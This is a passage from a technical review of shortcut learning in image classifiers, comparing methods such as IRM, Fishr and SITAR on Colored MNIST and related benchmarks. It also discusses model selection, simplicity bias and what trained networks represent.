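Koyama and Yamaguchi built an extended version in which it is a mistake to discard everything that varies between environments. They added a blue channel that is on in some images and off in others, at a rate that depends on the environment. The label flips with probability 0.25 when blue is off, as before, and with probability 0.75 when blue is on, so when blue is on the best guess is the opposite of the one the digit suggests. Red and green are still a shortcut, but blue is part of the core cue. A network that uses the digit and the blue channel can score 75% in every environment, while one that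 ignores colour and uses only the digit can fall to 25%. In the worst environment, ERM scored 17.6%, IRM scored 43.0%, and Koyama and Yamaguchi's own method, which penalises differences between the environments' training gradients, scored 59.4%.

### A counterexample with cleaner labels

Kamath and colleagues asked whether IRMv1 finds the same solution as the full IRM problem. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, $X_1$ for the half to which the digit belongs and $X_2$ for the colour. Both are $+1$ or $-1$, like the label $Y$. The digit disagrees with the label at rate $\alpha$, and the colour disagrees with it at rate $\beta_e$. With the original rates and a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1 finds the rule that depends only on the digit.

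They then lowered the label noise $\alpha$ to 0.1 and set the colour noise to 0.2 and 0.25. This makes the digit a better cue than colour, and even ERM classifies every image by its digit. The methods differ only in how much colour changes the strength of that answer. The table gives the strengths for a squared-error penalty, along with the average penalty in training and in a test environment where colour is wrong 90% of the time.

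| Method | Strength when colour agrees with digit | Strength when it disagrees | Penalty in the two training environments | Penalty in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 ends up relying on colour more than ERM does. To see why, write the output as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and let $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$. The slope in environment $e$ is zero when

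$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2$$

If $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, then both terms containing $b_e$ equal $b_e w_2$ and cancel. What remains is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1/2$, which has a solution with a non-zero colour weight:

$$w_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}}$$

The colour noise has dropped out, so this rule has a slope of zero in every environment, and adding environments can't expose it. Its penalty is lower than the digit rule's as long as the colour noise stays below about 0.28 in every environment. Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM.

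The rule goes undetected because the multiplier can only scale all the scores together. When the colour noise is 0.2, the average label in the direction of the digit is 0.95 if colour agrees and 0.38 if it disagrees. The rule's output of 0.96 is too strong when colour agrees, and its output of 0.29 is too weak when colour disagrees, but the effects of these errors on the slope cancel. Under the full IRM condition, each case would be checked separately.

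The square root is real and positive only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 (or, by symmetry, above 0.854), so the bad solution doesn't exist at the 25% label noise used by Arjovsky and colleagues. With the logistic penalty, which is more common in classification, a similar failure occurs below about 0.077. The success of IRMv1 on Colored MNIST therefore depended partly on the chosen level of label noise, and the method would have been less reliable with cleaner labels.

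Real networks reproduced only part of this. Kamath and colleagues trained the original architecture on coloured digits 100 times per method, with random settings. At the original noise rates, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test penalty than ERM. At the rates of the counterexample, the two did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 should do worse. IRMv1's failure was easier to see in a network that processes the grey image and the colour separately, and clearest when they made colour the stable cue instead of shape. In theory the swapped task is identical, so the difference must come from how networks handle shapes and colours, or from how well training finds the best solution.

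Limited data cause a further problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with 25% label noise and changed the rates by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. Requiring a slope of exactly zero in all three then left only one solution, which was to output zero for every image. In practice, $\lambda$ has to be large enough to suppress colour but small enough to tolerate sampling variation.

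Replacing the single multiplier with a richer classifier might avoid the counterexample. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) trains a separate classifier for each environment, which can be nonlinear, and the network uses their average. The paper proves that the solutions satisfying the IRM condition for that class of classifiers are exactly those in which no environment's penalty can be lowered by changing its own classifier.

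### Four ways to connect colour and label

In the original recipe the label determines the colour. That is an odd arrangement for photographs, where a person looks at the picture and then writes down the label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the original with three variants in which the connection arises differently:

- In the confounded variant, the colour copies the label flip instead of the label, again with errors at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. One colour therefore marks most of the wrong labels in training and most of the correct ones in the test.
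- In the hybrid variant, the colour copies the label with probability 0.8 and the flip with probability 0.2.
- In the covariate-shift variant, no labels flip. Ahuja and colleagues colour the digits at random and then keep or discard each image with a probability that depends on whether its colour matches its label. Colour ends up matching the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images in the three environments.

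In the confounded variant, colour alone is useless for predicting the label if both labels are equally common. In the environment with the 0.1 rate, one colour accounts for 70% of the images with label 1 and also 70% of those with label 0. Colour helps only in combination with the digit, by indicating when to reverse the answer. A network that learned this combination perfectly would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, but it would need more than the difference between the red and green sums.

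The table gives test accuracies for small and large training sets.

| Variant | Perfect digit rule | ERM, 1,000 images | IRM, 1,000 images | ERM, 60,000 images | IRM, 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 28.0% | 67.2% |
| Confounded | 75% | 34.8% | 34.4% | 32.4% | 55.1% |
| Hybrid | 75% | 34.6% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 67.2% |
| Covariate shift | 100% | 52.7% | 57.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

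IRM needed a lot of data. On the original version, it did no better than ERM with 1,000 or 5,000 images, and it reached 39.6% with 10,000 and 50.4% with 30,000, which makes sense because the method depends on distinguishing an 80% correlation from a 90% one. More data helped ERM little in the original and confounded variants, where colour improves the best possible training accuracy regardless of the number of images.

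Under covariate shift, ERM should suffice, because the digit always determines the label and so the best rule for the pooled training data is also the best rule for the test. Ahuja and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that ERM and IRM then approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. Their results fit this, as neither method was consistently ahead. ERM did better with 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000 images, and IRM did better with 1,000 and 10,000.

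This is also the only one of the four variants relevant to preference, because following colour lowers the network's training accuracy by 15 points. When trained on 60,000 images, ERM mostly followed the digit on a test where colour was misleading in 90% of the images. When trained on 1,000, it got nearly half of the test wrong. Some of those errors may come from following colour, but a network trained on so few images also misjudges digit shapes. Ahuja and colleagues report no run with random colours, which would show how many errors come from shape alone.

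## 2020–2026: What debiasing scores on Colored MNIST measure

Every method for suppressing a shortcut has settings to choose, such as the weight $\lambda$ of the IRM penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues chose theirs using the reversed test environment, which a user of the method wouldn't normally have. Colored MNIST still became a routine test for new debiasing methods, and the meaning of a score on it depends heavily on how the researchers chose the settings.

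### Choosing the settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under the same conditions. Their test program, DomainBed, is for domain generalization, the task of learning from several environments and then doing well in a new one. It has seven datasets, including Colored MNIST. For each method and each choice of test environment, they trained networks with 20 random combinations of settings and then picked a winner by one of three rules:

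- Training validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out trains again without one of the training environments, tests on the missing one, and picks the settings with the best average.
- Oracle selection picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the test environment itself.

The table gives accuracies on the environment with reversed colours. Group DRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors. CORAL and MMD push the network's internal features towards the same distribution in every environment, and C-DANN does this separately for each label.

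| Method | Training validation | Leave-one-out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| IRM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 10.0% | 10.2% | 37.4% |
| CORAL | 10.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MMD | 10.5% | 22.8% | 50.2% |
| C-DANN | 10.4% | 11.8% | 40.5% |

With training validation, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5%, which is what a network using only colour would score. This is almost unavoidable because held-back images from the training environments have the usual colours. A network that follows colour scores about 85% on them, while one that follows the digit can't exceed 75%. IRM's scores of 65.2% and 10.1% come from the same sets of 20 networks. Some of those networks had largely stopped using colour, but training validation didn't select them.

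Leave-one-out validation fails because Colored MNIST has only two training environments. Leaving one out means training on a single environment, so IRM has no differences between environments to exploit. Colour also correlates with the label in the same direction in both environments, so it still looks like the better cue on the one left out.

Oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 30.0%. ERM does nothing to remove a shortcut, so the 20-point gain came entirely from choosing, out of 20 networks, the one that scored best on reversed images. IRM's success should therefore be measured by its 35-point lead over ERM under oracle selection, not by its distance from 10%.

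The headline figures in DomainBed hide most of this because they average over three choices of test environment. ERM's 52.0% with training validation is the average of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. The two high scores come from runs that trained on the reversed environment. Colour then agreed with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so the digit was the better cue and ERM learned it. Averaging also shrinks IRM's 35-point lead under oracle selection to 12 points.

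Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark, and they argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Ramé, Dancette and Cord defend oracle selection in *Fishr* (2022). They argue that nobody would deploy a classifier without labelling at least some examples from the new conditions, and that the right strength for a penalty depends on whether the shortcut still holds under those conditions.

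The number of labels used for model selection matters. DomainBed uses a fifth of the test environment, which is roughly 4,700 labelled images if the three environments are equally large. Someone with that many reversed images could add them to the training set instead. This can work well. ERM scored about 73% when trained with reversed images, although those runs had four times as many.

### Settings that later papers inherited

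Ramé and colleagues list the settings that IRM used on the original dataset: 390 units per hidden layer, a learning rate of 0.0004898536566546834, and a penalty weight of 91257.18613115903 that takes effect at epoch 190 of 501. The long decimals arose because these settings were the best of 50 combinations tried in a random search. The training data alone gives no reason to choose epoch 190.

Ramé and colleagues used these settings unchanged for their own method, Fishr, which penalises differences between environments in the variance of the training gradients. This put Fishr at a disadvantage against IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned them for IRM. It also gave Fishr a schedule chosen partly by looking at results on reversed colours. With the penalty applied only to the last layer, Fishr scored 69.5% in this setup. In DomainBed, essentially the same method scored 34.0% on the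 reversed environment, even with oracle selection.

One likely cause is batch size, the number of images used in each training step. The original setup uses batches of 25,000, while DomainBed randomly picks a size between 8 and 512. With 64 images from each environment, the measured difference between an 80% and a 90% correlation has a standard error of about 6 points, so a true difference of 10 points is hard to detect. With 25,000 images, the standard error is 0.3 points. When Ramé and colleagues averaged the gradient variances over many steps, Fishr's score in DomainBed rose from 34.0% to 58.9%, which fits this explanation.

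### High scores that still depend on colour

The best test score in the original setup was 73.8%, from a version of Fishr that penalises only the layers before the last. Its training accuracy was 65.6%. A network that ignored colour would score about the same on both, so this one had probably learned to favour the opposite of the answer colour indicated. If memorisation played no part, the two scores imply that its answer matched the digit on about 83% of images where colour and digit indicated the same answer, and about 94% where they differed.

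This raises the score on the reversed test. By the same calculation, the network would score about 69% on digits with random colours. Ramé and colleagues also tested the three versions of Fishr on grey digits. They scored between 70.0% and 70.2%, compared with 69.5% to 73.8% on reversed colours. The wider range on reversed colours therefore seems to come mostly from differences in how the versions used colour, and very little from differences in how well they recognised digits.

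The grey test also shows that ERM had learned the shapes quite well. After training on coloured digits, it scored 14.0% on reversed colours but 71.0% on grey digits, slightly more than any version of Fishr. Colour outweighed shape when both were present. A network can therefore score low on reversed colours even if it has learned shape, because the score reflects which cue dominates its answers.

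### Different datasets under one name

Papers use the name Colored MNIST for quite different datasets. Recent versions include those in *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) and *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026). The table compares them with earlier ones, including the closely related Biased MNIST of Bahng and colleagues.

| Version | Classes | Coloured part | Colour in training | Colour in test | Flipped labels |
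|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 10 | digit | the digit's own colour, with random spread | random | none |
| Li and Vasconcelos | 10 | digit | the digit's own colour, with random spread | same rule, or grey | none |
| Nam and colleagues | 10 | digit | matches label in 95–99.5% | matches in 10% | none |
| Bahng and colleagues | 10 | background | matches label in 99–99.9% | matches in 10% | none |
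| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 | digit | matches in 80% and 90% | matches in 10% | 25% |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 2 | digit | two of 90%, 80% and 10% | the third | 25% |
| Ramé and colleagues, noise-free | 2 | digit | matches in 80% and 90% | matches in 10% | none |
| Pal and colleagues | 2 | digit | one environment, 50–100% | reversed | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | not stated | not stated | match rates differ by 0 to 80 points between environments | changed | too few to hold accuracy at 75% |

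Scores are comparable only within a row, and only if the networks and the selection rule are the same. For example, IRM's 70.2% on DomainBed, with oracle selection, is an average over three test environments, two of them easy. SITAR, the method of Pal and colleagues, scored 70.3% on reversed colours alone, after training on data in which colour matched every label. The test also changes between settings within Pal and colleagues' experiment. ERM's 0.0% at the strongest correlation implies that colour was wrong in every test image, whereas in their basic version it is right in 10%.

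Changing the label noise alone can reverse the ranking of methods. When Ramé and colleagues removed the flipped labels and kept the settings tuned for IRM, ERM scored 91.8% and IRM 82.2%. This agrees with Kamath and colleagues' counterexample, in which cleaner labels made the IRMv1 penalty unreliable. A paper that reports only the version with 25% label noise therefore shows IRM under the conditions that suit it best.

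Methods also differ in the information they require. IRM requires a label for the environment each image came from, while SITAR doesn't. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) proposes a method that requires the order in which the data were collected. It trains a network's features until a detector can no longer find changes in them over time. Shuffling the images would remove the order but leave the information SITAR uses intact, so a single ranking of all three methods would partly reflect the information each was given.

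### What makes this shortcut easy to remove

Anyone who knows that colour is the shortcut can remove it with one addition. Each digit in the two-class version is either all red or all green, so adding the two channels gives back the original grey image:

$$x_i^{\text{grey}} = r_i + g_i$$

Arjovsky and colleagues' network for grey images scored 73.0%, which shows that once colour is removed, little else prevents a good score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had to avoid removing the colour cue by accident. On their photographic datasets they followed common practice, randomly varying the colours during training and turning a tenth of the images grey, but they did not do this for the digits. A method that normally includes such steps would score well on Colored MNIST for reasons unrelated to its main idea.

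The ten-colour versions are slightly harder, because converting them to grey would leave brightness as a weaker shortcut. The standard conversion gives the teal of Kim and colleagues' 1s a brightness of about 90 out of 255, and the bondi blue of their 3s about 108.

The red–green shortcut is also a single yes-or-no fact about the whole image, which makes it easy to isolate, and SITAR takes advantage of this. It trains a network that compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can redraw the image, together with a classifier that works from those numbers. Throughout training, it measures how strongly each number correlates with the label and adds the most noise to those that correlate most strongly. When Pal and colleagues trained the compressing network without labels on Colored MNIST, one number had a correlation of about 0.72 with the label, and changing it altered the digit's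 colour while mostly preserving its shape.

SITAR relies on shortcuts correlating more strongly with the label than the core cue does. The basic version of Colored MNIST is built this way, with a correlation of 0.8 between colour and the label and 0.5 between the digit's half (0–4 or 5–9) and the label. SITAR still scored 70.2% when colour matched only 70% of the labels, which lowers colour's correlation to 0.4. Perhaps this was because no single number in the compressed code captured which half the digit was in. A dataset whose core cue did fit into one number would be a more demanding test, since SITAR might then suppress the core cue.

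Some versions test networks on backgrounds or colours that never occurred in training, such as the grey digits of Li and Vasconcelos. Errors may then come from the unfamiliar input as well as from the broken correlation. How much unfamiliarity matters can vary, since grey digits had little effect on the ERM network of Ramé and colleagues.

### When more data helps

Zhou and colleagues ask when a learner could remove a shortcut at all. In their mathematical model, an input has an invariant part, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and a spurious part, whose relation to the label may change. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ in the spurious part. If they don't differ, the data can't reveal which part is which, however many examples there are. If they do, then in one version of the model the number of examples needed per environment grows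 as

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $k$ the number of invariant ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments. Halving the difference between environments thus quadruples the data needed.

Even with enough examples, finding the invariant part of the data can take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which trying every candidate would find it from a moderate number of examples, but any efficient algorithm that did so would also solve another problem that they assume to be intractable. This hardness result depends on that assumption and concerns specially constructed cases. In a small simulation with 4 invariant dimensions out of 20, which leaves only 4,845 combinations to try, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Colored MNIST is close to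 the opposite extreme, and Zhou and colleagues cite it as an example of a low-dimensional shortcut that shifts strongly between environments.

The experiment with coloured digits uses the difference between the environments' colour-flip rates as a stand-in for $\gamma$. The oracle network receives grey images, while the colour-suppressing network receives coloured images but is explicitly penalised for retaining colour. At a difference of 0.4, accuracies under changed colours were as follows.

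| Training images | Grey oracle | Colour-suppressing | IRM | ERM | ERM's gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 69.0% | 13 points |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 3 points |

More data does not generally stop ERM from learning shortcuts. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments with the original recipe, it helped ERM little because colour predicted the label better than the digit did. Zhou and colleagues reported accuracies of 90% and above, which suggests that the digit was the better predictor in their version and would explain why ERM learned it. They also advise caution about the gap, since the oracle receives different input.

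Larger differences between the environments also improved accuracy. With 2,000 images, raising the difference in flip rates from 0 to 0.8 increased ERM's accuracy on its worst group of images from 54% to 76%, and IRM's from 61% to 84%. Part of this gain arose simply because colour predicted the label less well in the pooled images. When two equally large environments have flip rates that differ by 0.8, colour matches the label in only 40% to 60% of the pooled images, so it is nearly useless to ERM as a shortcut.

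The formula also gives a rough idea of why IRM needed so much data on the original dataset, where the flip rates differ by only 0.1. If the formula applied to neural networks as well as to the mathematical model, a difference of 0.1 would require 16 times as many images per environment as a difference of 0.4.

### Whether rankings carry over to natural images

Ramé and colleagues report DomainBed scores for 18 methods, all with oracle selection. IRM ranked second on Colored MNIST and ERM sixteenth, but IRM did worse than ERM on all five natural datasets, which consist of photographs, drawings and other pictures. On average over those five, ERM ranked fourth and IRM last.

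Across all 18 methods, the rank correlation between the Colored MNIST score and the average on the five natural datasets is −0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Several methods did extremely badly on the largest dataset, DomainNet. Without it, the correlation is −0.25, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few methods. There is no sign that doing well on Colored MNIST predicts doing well on the natural datasets, although Fishr ranked first on both.

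This comparison is somewhat unfair to Colored MNIST, because most of the natural datasets change the style of the pictures, such as from photographs to sketches, without reversing a shortcut. A closer comparison uses Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird, and CelebA, a set of face photographs where gender predicts hair colour. Pal and colleagues tested four methods on these and on coloured digits. JTT trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's errors, and LfF is the two-network method of Nam and colleagues. The table gives accuracy on reversed colours after training with a 90% correlation, and accuracy on the worst group of photographs.

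| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.3% | 47.2% | 72.6% |
| JTT | 61.2% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| LfF | 69.6% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| SITAR | 71.5% | 81.1% | 87.3% |

ERM ranked last everywhere and SITAR ranked first or tied for first, while JTT and LfF swapped places. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that IRM beat ERM on the worst groups of both photographic datasets, by 6 points on each when the shortcut was strong. Rankings seem to carry over better when the photographs also contain one known shortcut, but the evidence is thin because only a handful of methods were compared.

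The size of a method's lead carries over much less well. When Pal and colleagues removed every conflicting example from training, SITAR scored 70.3% on the digits and the other three methods scored 0%. On Waterbirds, under the same restriction and without pretrained features, SITAR's worst-group accuracy was 31.0% and ERM's was 23.9%, a lead of about 7 points instead of 70. Pal and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to the background, which is spread over the whole picture and hard to reduce to one number.

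### The case for keeping it

Ramé and colleagues treat Colored MNIST as a proof of concept that can't establish how well a method will work on real data. It is still useful for checking whether a method works for the stated reason, because the correct behaviour is known and the networks are small. When their penalty took effect at epoch 190, the errors in the two training environments became more similar, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, as the theory predicted.

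Colored MNIST can also expose failures that the natural datasets miss. CORAL ranked second of the 18 methods on the five natural datasets, but in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments it scored only 29.4% on reversed colours with oracle selection, no better than ERM. About half the digits are red in each training environment, so a feature that records only colour has the same average and spread in both, which leaves CORAL no difference to correct. The relation between colour and label does differ, but CORAL's correction does not use the labels.

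## 2020–2021: Easy and hard cues in Trifeature and DiagViB-6

A network's answers on images with conflicting cues show which cue it uses, but not what else it has learned. For example, Ramé and colleagues' ERM network mostly followed colour on digits with reversed colours, but could still recognise grey digits. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen asked which cues remain detectable inside a network when several of them predict the label.

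To find out, they looked at activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. A factor's decodability is how accurately a linear classifier can predict it from these activations. A network represents a factor if the factor is decodable, and uses it if changing the factor changes the network's answers. A network can easily represent a cue without using it, but using a cue without representing it is harder, because a cue can't affect the answers unless the activations carry it in some form.

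### Ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours

Hermann and Lampinen generated an image dataset called Trifeature. Each image contains one of ten shapes, such as a triangle, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The shape is drawn within a 128 by 128 pixel square, rotated by up to 45 degrees and placed at random in a 224 by 224 pixel image. The texture is rotated separately. There are 100 images of each of the 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 in all.

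They trained two standard convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify images by one of the three factors. The training images contained only seven values of each factor, and the validation images included values of the other two factors that were absent from training. For example, a network trained to classify colour was tested on unfamiliar shapes.

After training, they froze the network, recorded the activations $h(x)$ of one layer for each image $x$, and trained a decoder to predict a factor's value $k$:

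$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k^\top h(x) + b_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{w_j^\top h(x) + b_j}}$$

The decoder has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each value, and no hidden layers. Hermann and Lampinen trained it on images in which the three factors varied independently. If every triangle had been red, for example, the decoder could have identified the shape from the colour. Random guessing among seven values gives 14.3% accuracy.

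### What one can read from an untrained network

Colour, shape and texture were all decodable above chance from untrained networks, whose weights are random. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. In both networks, shape was the next most decodable and texture the least. Random filters respond differently to red and blue, which is probably why colour is so easy to decode. Shape depends on how edges are arranged across the image, and random filters preserve less of that information.

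Hermann and Lampinen found a similar result with Navon images, in which small copies of one letter form a different, large letter. A decoder identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with only about 25% accuracy from ResNet-50. Chance accuracy was 4.3%.

Training a network to identify one factor made that factor more decodable, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other factors usually became less decodable than in the untrained network, although they stayed above chance. Hermann and Lampinen call these effects enhancement and suppression.

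### When two cues predict the label perfectly

Hermann and Lampinen then made two factors predict the label perfectly, as in a diagonal set, while the third factor varied freely.

When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training and shape much less so. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was more decodable. The order was the same in AlexNet and ResNet-50. In some of AlexNet's layers, the less decodable cue was harder to decode after training than in the untrained network. This happened to shape even though it predicted every label in the training data.

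In both pairs, the network favored the cue that was more decodable before training, which suggests a way to predict what a network will learn with little computation. Two pairs are weak evidence, since random outcomes would match the order a quarter of the time. The experiment also covers only what the networks represent, because Hermann and Lampinen don't report how the networks classify Trifeature images with conflicting cues.

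In other runs, one factor always determined the label and a second factor matched it in only some of the images. The second factor's decodability generally stayed at or below its level in an untrained network, and varied little with the match rate. It rose slightly above that level only at 90%, the highest rate in this experiment.

### A linear cue against an exclusive-or

Colour and shape differ in many ways besides difficulty. Hermann and Lampinen therefore built a second task, without images, in which they could define difficulty exactly. Each input is a list of 32 bits. The first 16 carry an easy cue, which a weighted sum of the bits can compute. The other 16 carry a hard cue, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

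$$x_a \oplus x_b = x_a + x_b - 2x_a x_b$$

Neither bit alone gives any information about the result, and no weighted sum equals the product $x_a x_b$, so a network needs a hidden layer to compute it.

Hermann and Lampinen trained five-layer networks on 256 examples. The XOR cue had a predictivity of 90% in every run, and the linear cue had between 50% and 100%. They measured how much each network used a cue by testing it on new examples in which the other cue no longer predicted the label. They measured how well the network represented each cue by training decoders on its last hidden layer.

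When the linear cue had low predictivity, the networks used the XOR cue, so 256 examples were enough to learn it. When the linear cue's predictivity reached 80%, the networks relied on it more than on the XOR cue, although it was still 10 points less predictive and so fit the training data less well. The linear rule gets about 51 of the 256 examples wrong, and the XOR rule about 26.

The XOR cue was easy to detect statistically. The 16 bits form 120 possible pairs. The XOR of the right pair agrees with the label in about 230 of the 256 examples, while that of a wrong pair agrees in about 128, give or take 8, so checking every pair would reveal the right one. The difficulty seems to come from ordinary training, which adjusts the weights gradually and gets no signal from either bit alone.

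Decoders could recover the linear cue fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but they could recover the XOR cue reliably only when the network used it. A decoder with a hidden layer did little better than a linear one, so the networks had not simply stored the XOR in a form that linear decoders miss. Decoders could still recover single input bits with about 80% accuracy, but if the errors on two such bits are independent, combining them gives the right XOR only 68% of the time.

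In runs where the linear cue's predictivity was 65%, a decoder could read that cue with about 75% accuracy before training, while its accuracy on the XOR cue was at chance. The networks learned the linear cue first. Their use of it and its decodability both peaked early, then declined as they learned the XOR cue.

According to *Representation biases* (2025), the order in which a network learns the two cues explains only part of the gap between them in its activations. Pretraining the network on the hard cue narrows that gap. Another reason for the gap may be that a network can compute a nonlinear cue in several ways. Hermann and Lampinen sketch two for XOR. One hidden unit can detect whether both bits are on and another whether at least one is, or each unit can detect one of the two combinations that make XOR true. Activations varied more from run to run in networks that relied on the XOR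 cue than in networks that relied on the linear cue.

### Digits stacked on photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured only which cues networks use. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions of the input. Researchers have proposed several explanations for it, some based on counting how many weight settings encode each function, but Shah and colleagues mainly wanted to know how strong it can be.

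"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" defines the simplicity of a numerical cue as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that cue allows. A linear cue needs only one piece, because the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero. In a "5-slab" cue, the classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

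One of Shah and colleagues' datasets has 50 inputs, of which one is a linear cue and 49 are 5-slab cues. Each cue predicts the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled the values of a cue among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label but leaves its range unchanged. They scored the networks by AUC, which is 1 if the outputs rank every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. Shuffling the linear cue lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.5, but shuffling all 49 slab cues together left it at 1.0. Even when they raised the number of slab cues to 249, the networks used only the linear cue.

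The image version places an MNIST digit above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every picture shows either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four large convolutional networks on these pictures and on two other pairings of classes. Shuffling the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.54, while shuffling the photographs had no effect.

However, a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 100% when the digits were present, so relying on the digit half of the picture also led to fewer errors.

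A further experiment with numerical cues removes this objection by making the simple cue less predictive. Shah and colleagues made the linear cue ambiguous for a tenth of the points, which capped its accuracy at 95%, and combined it with 7-slab cues that were always right. Networks trained on the slab cues alone reached 100% accuracy on new data. With the noisy linear cue present, six networks of different sizes scored 94.0% to 94.9%, and shuffling the linear cue reduced their accuracy to chance. An extensive search over training settings didn't improve the results.

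The same six networks scored 98.4% to 99.9% on their training data, which is more than the linear cue allows. They must have fitted many of the ambiguous points in a way that didn't generalise to new data, even though any slab cue would have classified those points correctly. Once a network has memorised them, little training error remains to make it learn the harder cue.

Shah and colleagues found the same preference with other optimisers and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The starting weights did affect the result. When training began from a network that relied only on slab cues, the final network used both those cues and the linear cue.

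A shortcut does much less damage when it is harder to learn than the core cue. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) compares easy and hard shortcuts in stacked images of two classes. Blanking out the shortcut left accuracy above 98% when the shortcut was the harder half, but reduced accuracy to about 50%, or chance, when it was the easier half. Nam and colleagues had found much the same when they swapped the roles of digit and colour.

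### What survives in the activations

Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the networks' answers, but the networks could still have learned something about cars and trucks. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested for this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They placed 0s and 1s above pictures of 7s and 9s, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The upper digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

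At 100%, the networks scored 0% on their worst group of test images, so they followed the upper digit on every image in that group. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a linear decoder on the activations of the last convolutional layer, using images in which all combinations were equally common. Even in networks that had scored 0%, the decoder distinguished 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. When 1% of a network's training images were counterexamples, the decoder recovered the core cue for all three kinds of picture almost as well as it did from a network trained without the shortcut.

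They also tested the networks with the upper half blacked out. This is a less reliable measure of what a network has learned, because a 1 contains less ink than a 0. A network that relies on the upper half may therefore mistake a blank upper half for a 1.

The findings of Kirichenko and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen, and Shah and colleagues are fairly compatible. Kirichenko and colleagues present their result as contrary to the other two, although they later say that it doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues' findings. Hermann and Lampinen also found that a suppressed visual cue usually remained partly decodable. Shah and colleagues measured only their networks' answers, so the networks may have represented more than they used.

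Networks do seem to miss part of the core cue when the shortcut is perfectly predictive and much easier to learn than the core cue. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports an experiment with digits and CIFAR photographs in which retraining only the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a baseline network. The networks distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, compared with 98.30% for the baseline, so the missing information mostly concerned finer distinctions. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) finds signs in a similar ten-class dataset that training can erase features present in the random starting network.

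The cue a network uses can also change while its representation stays fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, drew handwritten digits with textured strokes and computed ten fixed representations of them, from raw pixels to the activations of large pretrained networks. They trained a linear classifier on each representation to identify the digit. The table gives averages on images where digit and texture conflict.

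| Texture matches digit in training | Answers that follow the digit | Answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

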